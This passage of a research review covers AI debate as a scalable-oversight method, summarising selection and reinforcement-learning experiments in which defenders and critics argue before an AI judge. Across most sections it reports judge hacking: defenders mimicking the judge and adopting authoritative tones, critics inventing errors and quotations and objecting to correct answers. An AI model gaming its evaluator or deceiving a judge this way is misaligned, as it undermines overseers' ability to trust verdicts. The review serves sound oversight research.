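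Sonnet 4.6 was the main debater, and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B was the main judge. The researchers repeated the experiments with GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 as debaters and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B as judges. They switched off Sonnet's reasoning to save money. This put the critic at a disadvantage because it often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

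### Selecting against the judge alone

With no critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's score made the defender's programs look better to the judge, but fewer of them were correct. On the ARC puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) also found this kind of judge hacking on LiveCodeBench. It used an AI judge's scores to pick the best of 16 solutions, and several judges accepted wrong programs too often. The size and even the direction of the error depended on the instructions. When a one-word change made the instructions more lenient, Llama and Mistral judges went from rejecting too many solutions to accepting too many.

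Making the judge commit to its own solution before scoring reduced the problem for judges that could solve the task, but made it worse for a small model that couldn't. A capable judge may therefore be able to reduce the problem without a critic. In scalable oversight, though, developers can't assume the judge can solve the task.

### Adding an ordinary critic

Adding a critic generally improved accuracy in Arcadia Alignment's experiments. In programming and formal proofs, the judge approved the defender's selected answers less often, but those answers were correct more often, so the critic partly offset the harm from selecting against the judge alone.

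This ordinary critic was already hostile. It was told that its only job was to argue that the solution was wrong, and that it must not concede. The experiment therefore shows that a critic can be useful even if it has to object to every answer, but not whether a milder critic would have done as well.

Forced objections may do less harm here because the procedure only ranks solutions. If they lower every solution's score by 0.2, the ranking doesn't change. A judge who has to approve or reject each answer separately could reject many right ones after the same drop. For ranking, the critic only has to lower the scores of wrong solutions more than those of right ones.

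Debates also use more text and computing time, which might have explained the improvement. As a control, the researchers let Sonnet think before writing its solutions, with a budget equal to the longest critique and rebuttal combined. This improved its solutions in all three domains, but selection against the judge alone still lowered accuracy in two of them. Debate still worked better than extra thinking on programming and ARC puzzles, but worse on formal proofs.

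The results may also have arisen because the judge did not reason before deciding, so the researchers repeated the programming experiment with a judge that did, and took eight verdicts per exchange. Results improved when there was no critic but otherwise changed little.

### Selecting harsher critiques

Selecting the harshest of ten critiques made essentially no difference to average accuracy in any of the three domains. The results were similar across the judges and in a second set of 30 questions drawn at random from those Sonnet solved sometimes but not always.

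Results for individual programming questions varied more. Harsher selection helped on five of the ten questions, where the critic could sometimes find an input that made the program fail. It hurt on at least one other, where even the strongest critique had no working counterexample. In that critique, the critic worked through two inputs, admitted that the program handled both, and insisted that a more complicated input would break it.

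One successful attack shows what persuasive selection can reward. In the task, a walker starts at the centre of a network with *N* arms, each *M* steps long, and moves at random until it has visited every point. The program must calculate the average number of moves. The defender guessed a formula that matched the sample answer. Two critiques tested the formula on *N* = 2 and *M* = 1, which is a centre with one point on each side.

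The formula gives 6. In one critique, the critic also calculated 6 and found no error, and the judge gave the solution a score of 0.59. In the other, the critic claimed that the right answer was 4, and the score fell to 0. Arcadia Alignment calls the second critique a successful counterexample, and the formula is wrong for this input. But the right answer is 5, because the first move always reaches one end, and reaching the other end from there takes four moves on average. The critic's answer of 4 would have made a correct program look wrong too.

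A critic can help without being right in every detail, but this case shows that selection can favour false evidence if it persuades the judge.

### Averaging many critiques

The comparison between ordinary and harsher critics also hides a benefit of having many critiques. The ordinary critic's score for each solution averages up to 50 critiques, so it is much more reliable than a score based on a single critique.

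In the invented example, if the judge reads one random critique of each solution, the wrong solution comes out ahead whenever it gets the critique that leaves it at 0.75, which happens half the time. Averaging over both critiques always puts the right solution ahead.

A quick investigation, reported in a follow-up comment on the post, separated these two uses of extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores had a large effect, while giving more weight to the harshest critiques had very little, except in programming debates with rebuttals. Developers who can generate several critiques may therefore gain more by averaging the judge's scores than by showing the judge only the most damaging critique. The benefit of the "ordinary critic" may also be larger than a single critique would provide.

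### When rebuttals helped and hurt

Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming tasks and ARC puzzles. It lowered accuracy on formal proofs, even though the defender won more often. This was probably because rebuttals persuaded the judge to accept faulty proofs. The instructions forbade the defender from conceding, so it had to defend a faulty proof as firmly as a correct one.

It is less clear why this happened only with proofs. A judge may find it harder to tell whether a Lean command does what the defender claims than to follow a program on a small input or compare individual cells in a puzzle, but Arcadia Alignment did not test this explanation. Selecting the most persuasive rebuttals made no further difference in any domain.

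Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals, but they measured the accuracy of verdicts. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a rebuttal can help by improving the ranking of solutions, even if the judge still wrongly accepts or rejects many of them.

### Could a harsher critic still have a small benefit?

The researchers don't conclude that harsher critics are useless. They give three reasons why their method could miss a small benefit.

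When the defender has few solutions to choose from, no critic can improve the result much. If 30% of solutions are right, even a perfect judge choosing between two random ones can pick a right one at most 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²). Mild selection of critiques also changes the ranking of solutions only slightly.

Stronger selection could have a larger effect, but it makes the estimates noisier. With best-of-ten selection from 50 critiques, the five harshest carry 65% of the weight, up from 10% with an ordinary critic. As a result, one unusually convincing false objection can strongly affect a solution's score.

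The small number of questions adds to the uncertainty. If one of the ten programming questions went from always wrong to always right, average accuracy would rise by ten points. In programming debates with rebuttals, harsher selection seemed to help slightly when the defender also selected strongly, but the 95% confidence intervals for the effect included zero.

Two domains also had little room for improvement because, with rebuttals, the defender's accuracy was already close to its ceiling. Harder questions, on which an ordinary critic is not enough, would be a better test.

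Greater pressure on the defender might also change the result. Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-ten selection is strong enough to be informative, since it raised accuracy by 20 to 40% and caused judge hacking in some settings. But training can push a defender much further and teach it tricks that work on many questions, whereas selection only picks among solutions to a single question. A harsher critic might become useful only once the defender has learned to beat an ordinary one. Some of the accuracy curves with a critic had begun to bend downwards, which may be an early sign of this. When Kenton and colleagues trained both sides in 2026, they found that the main benefit of debate emerged over the course of training.

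## What happens when critic and defender are trained to beat each other?

Training a defender against a critic can stop the defender from learning to fool an AI judge, but the critic may then learn to fool the judge instead. In Google DeepMind's experiments with mathematics problems, a defender trained against a critic became slightly more accurate than one trained alone and stayed accurate for much longer. The researchers got this result only after limiting the length of the critiques. All the judges in the training experiments described here were AI models.

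### How the training loop works

Unlike best-of-*n* selection, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In 2026 Kenton and colleagues trained a defender and a critic in repeated rounds.

1. The defender reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads the whole exchange and gives eight separate verdicts on whether the defender's final answer is right.
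4. The defender's reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so six favourable verdicts out of eight give the defender 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with higher rewards become more likely, and the next round begins.

A single model plays both roles under different instructions, so both rewards update the same model. The researchers keep the earlier part of a debate fixed and sample several versions of the next turn to find out which work best. If four critiques of the same solution earn rewards of 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75, training favours critiques like the last one. About half of the debates train the defender and half train the critic.

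The judge does not learn during training, so a trick that fools it keeps working unless an opponent exposes it. The researchers use an answer key to measure the results, but not to set the rewards. After training, they keep only the defender's first answer, so the critic matters only because it affects how the defender learns to answer.

### Debaters and consultants in 2024

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to win debates could make a judge more accurate. Ansh Radhakrishnan had tried this in 2023 and found no significant improvement. Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to defend assigned answers to questions about stories that the judge could not read. They fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Before fine-tuning, the judge had agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants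 defended the wrong answer in half the cases.

The debaters began by imitating transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. They then wrote two versions of each speech, and the researchers continued the debate from each version to estimate the judge's final confidence in the speaker's side. Training made the debaters more likely to produce the version with the higher estimate, by an amount that depended on the difference between the two estimates. Consultants went through a similar process without an opponent.

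The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this stage. When two copies of it debated, the judge was four percentage points more accurate than with the untrained version. Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge agreed with them about half the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate after hearing them.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. Consultants quoted less, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated quotes from their first. The debaters' success also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. Their win rates with GPT-4o and the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have learned what persuaded one particular judge, while the debaters seem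 to have learned to present evidence that another judge also found convincing.

Replying to the opponent seems to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. Across training stages, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates, 75% after double consultancy, 72% when the researchers averaged its scores for two separate consultancies, and 68% after a single consultancy. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, which leave no room for replies, as after two-turn debates. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from letting the judge compare both sides. The consultants had trained without an opponent, so better training, rather than the replies, may explain part of the two-point gap between debate and double consultancy.

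The experiment measured the judge's accuracy but could not show whether training leads a defender to choose better answers, because the researchers assigned the answers.

### Mathematics with and without a critic

In a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, Kenton and colleagues let the defender write its own answer and showed the judge the whole problem. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The researchers used half for training and half for validation, which measures accuracy on problems the model has not trained on.

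The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The defender started slightly below this level but soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training. The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the same defender. In one, the judge set the reward without a critic. In the other, the reward came from the answer key, which gives an approximate upper limit on what a judge's rewards could achieve.

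| Source of the defender's reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

The exact share is quite uncertain. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the peak without a critic, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The figures combine four debate runs and three runs without a critic, but there was only one training run with the answer key. If the true peak with the answer key were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same two-point gain would close about two-thirds of the gap.

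### Why stable accuracy matters more than two points

The larger difference between training with and without a critic appeared after the defender's accuracy peaked. Without a critic, accuracy then fell while the defender's reward kept rising. The judge's MCC, which measures how well its verdicts track the truth, declined steadily. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak about 40% of the way through training, and the judge's MCC remained stable for much longer.

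Developers who trained without a critic but had an answer key could stop when accuracy peaked and lose only two points. But they could also use the answer key to train the model directly, so they would not need debate. They would need debate for tasks such as open-ended research, where they would not know when accuracy had peaked and could easily train for too long.

This does not show up in the reward. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports an extreme case in which models trained on their own verdicts about school mathematics problems. The share of answers that the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that was correct stayed at 20%.

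In Google DeepMind's runs without a critic, the defender adopted a more authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared problems faulty. It also inserted comments that imitated the judge or an opponent, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

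One problem shows how the judge could adopt a defender's mistake. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever she has time. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The defender counted the ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 were still on the pile, and got 2⁷ = 128. It wrongly assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch.

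But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the letter might arrive at any point in the afternoon. For each set of *k* earlier letters that could remain, there are therefore *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, which makes 704 in total. The judge repeated the defender's assumption and approved its answer of 128.

A critic has an incentive to look for such assumptions. In another problem, the defender had to minimise an expression. It found a lower bound for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic, limited to 100 words, pointed out that no real solution reaches this bound. The judge checked the claim and rejected the answer.

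Showing the judge a rival solution without criticism did not have the same effect. In a preliminary experiment, having the judge choose the better of two solutions to the same problem led to faster judge hacking than having it score solutions separately. The critic's arguments therefore seem to matter more than the presence of a competitor.

Judge hacking also carries over easily to new problems. When the reward came from the answer key, the defender earned much more reward on problems it had trained on than on new ones. This gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

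Debate training also changed the defender more slowly. To keep training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to a quarter of its usual value. Only about half of each batch trained the defender. A defender that learns more slowly may take longer to discover how to fool the judge. The slower pace probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the defender did not show the same hacking behaviour even late in debate training. A run without a critic at the same slow pace would show how much of the effect comes from the critic.

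### Does it matter whether the critic is told to be honest?

Because of how they were rewarded, critics told to confirm correct solutions (the "Honest Broker" prompt) were as adversarial after training as those told to attack (the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt). This happened even though the Honest Broker prompt described misleading the judge as a failure of the critic's role.

If the defender is right and all eight verdicts favour it, a critic that agrees gets no reward. A critic that objects and wins one verdict gets 0.125. The reward for objecting is therefore at least as high as the reward for agreeing, even when there is nothing to object to. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. It learned to point out steps that the defender had skipped or not justified, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, which occasionally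 won a few verdicts but rarely a majority.

The study gives no separate accuracy figures for the two prompts, and only one of the four main debate runs used the more hostile one. The judge's instructions also reduced the difference between the prompts. In every debate, the judge was told that the critic had been instructed to find flaws even in correct solutions, although the Honest Broker had been instructed to do the opposite. A judge that relied on this description would have little reason to trust one critic more than the other.

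Kenton and colleagues then tried much more extreme instructions, telling the defender to give a convincing wrong answer. Its accuracy started out much lower, and in one early solution it even wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training still brought it to about the same peak accuracy as a defender with ordinary instructions, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win.

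However, training did not make the critic honest in one experiment with a weaker judge. The researchers told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, and it was still inventing errors late in training. The judge believed many of them, so the reward gave the critic no reason to stop. Compared with debates under ordinary instructions, the judge's verdicts were worse, but the defender's peak accuracy was about the same.

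These results suggest that how adversarial a trained critic becomes depends more on rewards than on prompts. But instructions are a fairly mild test, because a model that had learned dishonest aims in earlier training might not abandon them as easily. The researchers left that case for future work.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

Critique length mattered much more than the prompt. In preliminary experiments without a length limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour longer text, and the critic learned to exploit this. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues add that the defender's accuracy collapsed. This is likely because a defender that loses almost every debate gets nearly the same reward for right and wrong answers, so training no longer teaches it which are better.

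The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. They told the critic to stay within the limit and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. The limit applied only to the text the judge could see, so the critic could still reason at any length before writing.

All three word limits prevented the collapse. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, but the defender's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy developed similarly during training and peaked at a similar level under all three limits. The study can't show which limit works best, because they pooled the runs without giving separate figures and the main comparison had only one run per limit. It does show that a critic with no word limit can have too much power over the judge.

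The critic has an advantage partly because it speaks second, so it can adapt its attack to the solution, whereas the defender has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. Kenton and colleagues consider this partly desirable, because it forces the defender to be very convincing. They compare the critic to a motivated defence lawyer who makes the best possible case whatever the facts. They think the critic may even lie without defeating the purpose of debate, as long as the defender's first answer is correct and aligned with what its developers want.

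This argument has limits. If the critic's lies win too often, the defender's reward stops reflecting the truth, as happened without a word limit. The same model also learns both roles. Kenton and colleagues mention that the roles may interfere with each other's learning. Bluffing habits the model learns as a critic could also conceivably affect its behavior elsewhere. Separate models would avoid this but use twice as much memory.

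A short limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle error. The judge rules on the final answer, not the reasoning, and a solution can contain a mistake but still end with the right number. A critic who finds a faulty step may therefore also need to show that the final answer is wrong. On difficult problems, 100 words may not be enough for both.

The researchers tested whether either side was still learning by having each play against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The defender seemed to improve until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. They found no clear sign of the cycle that Irving, Christiano and Amodei had warned about, in which models lose the ability to expose lies and then start lying again. But comparisons between nearby versions could miss a slow cycle.

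### An extra round for a weaker judge

The researchers also tested a weaker judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. Without a critic, the defender hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic made the judge's MCC more stable, and adding a rebuttal from the defender made it more stable still. Accuracy on validation problems was also lowest without a critic and highest with both a critic and a rebuttal.

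With both a critic and a rebuttal, the weaker judge could train a defender nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and a critic alone. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, adding the rebuttal showed no benefit. Extra rounds may therefore be worthwhile mainly when the judge cannot check much without them.

In one exchange, the critic told the weaker judge to look closely at how the defender had analysed a function, but did not identify an error. The defender explained why the calculation was correct, and the judge correctly ruled in its favour. Without the rebuttal, the judge would have had only the critic's vague warning to rely on.

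The arguments were often poor. With the weaker judge, critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the defender had misread the question. Defenders' rebuttals used capital letters and made accusations in return. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read a rebuttal.

The rebuttal adds argument, but it also reduces the critic's advantage by giving the defender the last word. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. If the reduced advantage matters more, the weaker judge benefited mainly from a better balance between the players rather than from more disagreement.

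### When the critic learned to mislead the judge

In a smaller experiment, the defender improved even while the judge got worse. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or an untrained copy of the Qwen model.

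They tested a two-turn debate (an answer and a critique) and a four-turn debate that added a rebuttal and a final response from the critic. With the weaker judge, both versions led to more accurate answers than training a consultant without a critic, but less accurate answers than training with an answer key. With the stronger judge, the methods gave similar results. This judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start of training, so the critic had little to add.

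In the four-turn debates, however, both judges increasingly rejected correct answers. The weaker judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake. Sometimes it accepted the solution in its first critique and attacked it in its final turn, when the defender could no longer reply. The same change was slower and less extreme with the stronger judge.

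The defender could still improve because the training algorithm measured each attempt's reward relative to the average of eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic has misled the judge so badly that the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. If half of the attempts are right, the average reward is 0.12. Right answers then score 0.08 above that on average and wrong ones 0.08 below, so training still favours right answers.

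Wells and colleagues suggest that such a protocol might be acceptable if developers only care about the defender's answers. It would then be important that right and wrong answers keep earning different rewards. If the critic became persuasive enough to win every time, that difference would disappear, and developers might not notice without an answer key.

Wells and colleagues used a single training run per condition and describe their results as preliminary. They also spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, which may have exaggerated debate's lead.

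### Why did the two experiments differ?

Both experiments improved the defender's accuracy, but the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer in the Google DeepMind study. The two set-ups differed in several ways at once.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Similar to a hard school competition | Harder part of the MATH set |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
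| Private reasoning | No length limit reported | At most 768 tokens per turn |
| Visible critique | 50, 100 or 150 words | At most 768 tokens per turn |
| Last word | Critic, or defender when there was a rebuttal | Critic |
| Debate runs in the main comparison | Four | One for each protocol and judge |

Wells and colleagues mainly blame their protocol, in which the critic always earned more by objecting and always spoke last. Both features probably contributed, but even together they are not enough to explain the difference, because the critic in Google DeepMind's main experiment had the same incentive and also spoke last, yet the judge's MCC stayed stable.

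The limit on critiques is a stronger explanation because Google DeepMind's own critics also misled the judge when they could write at length. Wells and colleagues' critics could write up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 550 to 600 English words. That is several times as much as even the loosest word limit allowed, and in four-turn debates they could write that much twice.

The judge's ability probably mattered too, since critics in both studies misled weaker judges more easily. When Kenton and colleagues kept the word limit but weakened their judge, critics bluffed often and the verdicts became much less reliable, so a word limit doesn't protect every judge.

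Kenton and colleagues emphasise task difficulty. They argue that Qwen could already solve most of the easier MATH problems, and that Wells and colleagues had to restrict Qwen's private reasoning to leave room for improvement. If 95% of solutions are right, only 5 of every 100 debates give an honest critic a real error to report, and a critic rewarded for winning has to invent objections in the other 95. If two-thirds are right, about 33 of every 100 debates contain a real error, and training can reward the critic for finding it.

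A limit on reasoning could also push the critic toward false objections, because checking a long solution takes much more reasoning than making a general claim that the proof is incomplete. But limiting the defender's reasoning should produce more mistakes for the critic to find, so the overall effect is unclear. Neither study varied the difficulty of the problems or the critic's reasoning while holding everything else constant.

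The evidence is therefore strongest for critique length and the judge's ability, because the researchers varied these within an experiment. Repeating Wells and colleagues' experiment with a 100-word limit would be a simple test of how much of the difference comes from length.

### Does the critic need to learn, and what should it be paid for?

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues also tried less intense competition by allowing draws or using critics that did not learn. These versions did no better than training without a critic, and some did worse. The researchers concluded that the critic must train alongside the defender.

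Other evidence points the other way. Arcadia Alignment used best-of-*n* selection and found no detectable benefit from optimising the critic as well as the defender. Wells and colleagues also mention forthcoming work from the same group in which a fixed critic may outperform a trained one in settings similar to theirs. A fixed critic can't learn new ways to mislead the judge, but a defender may eventually learn to beat it. Which problem is worse probably depends on how long training lasts and how easily the critic can sway the judge.

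A more direct solution is to reward the critic for honesty. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic to lead the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting or opposing the defender. The critic improved only slowly. In a separate test, the same model learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, so the main difficulty was persuading the judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely in response to the critic, or its verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from.

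This result is discouraging for protocols that rely on a cooperative critic, although it doesn't show that the approach can't work. The experiment also used an answer key, which developers wouldn't have on the tasks where they most need debate. An adversarial reward doesn't need one because it depends only on the judge's verdict.

Wells and colleagues suggest keeping the competition but penalizing the critic heavily when the defender can show that an objection is baseless. They also propose having both sides submit their final statements at the same time, so that neither has the last word. They have not yet shown that these changes would work, and they warn that fixing one failure may only reveal a subtler one. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for objections that the judge can check, such as a specific input on which a program fails, rather than for disagreement in general.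 This advice is sensible but untested, since it comes from debates without training.

Rewarding the critic differently may create new problems. In prover-estimator debate, the critic has to give accurate probabilities instead of objecting to every claim. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested this protocol with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions.
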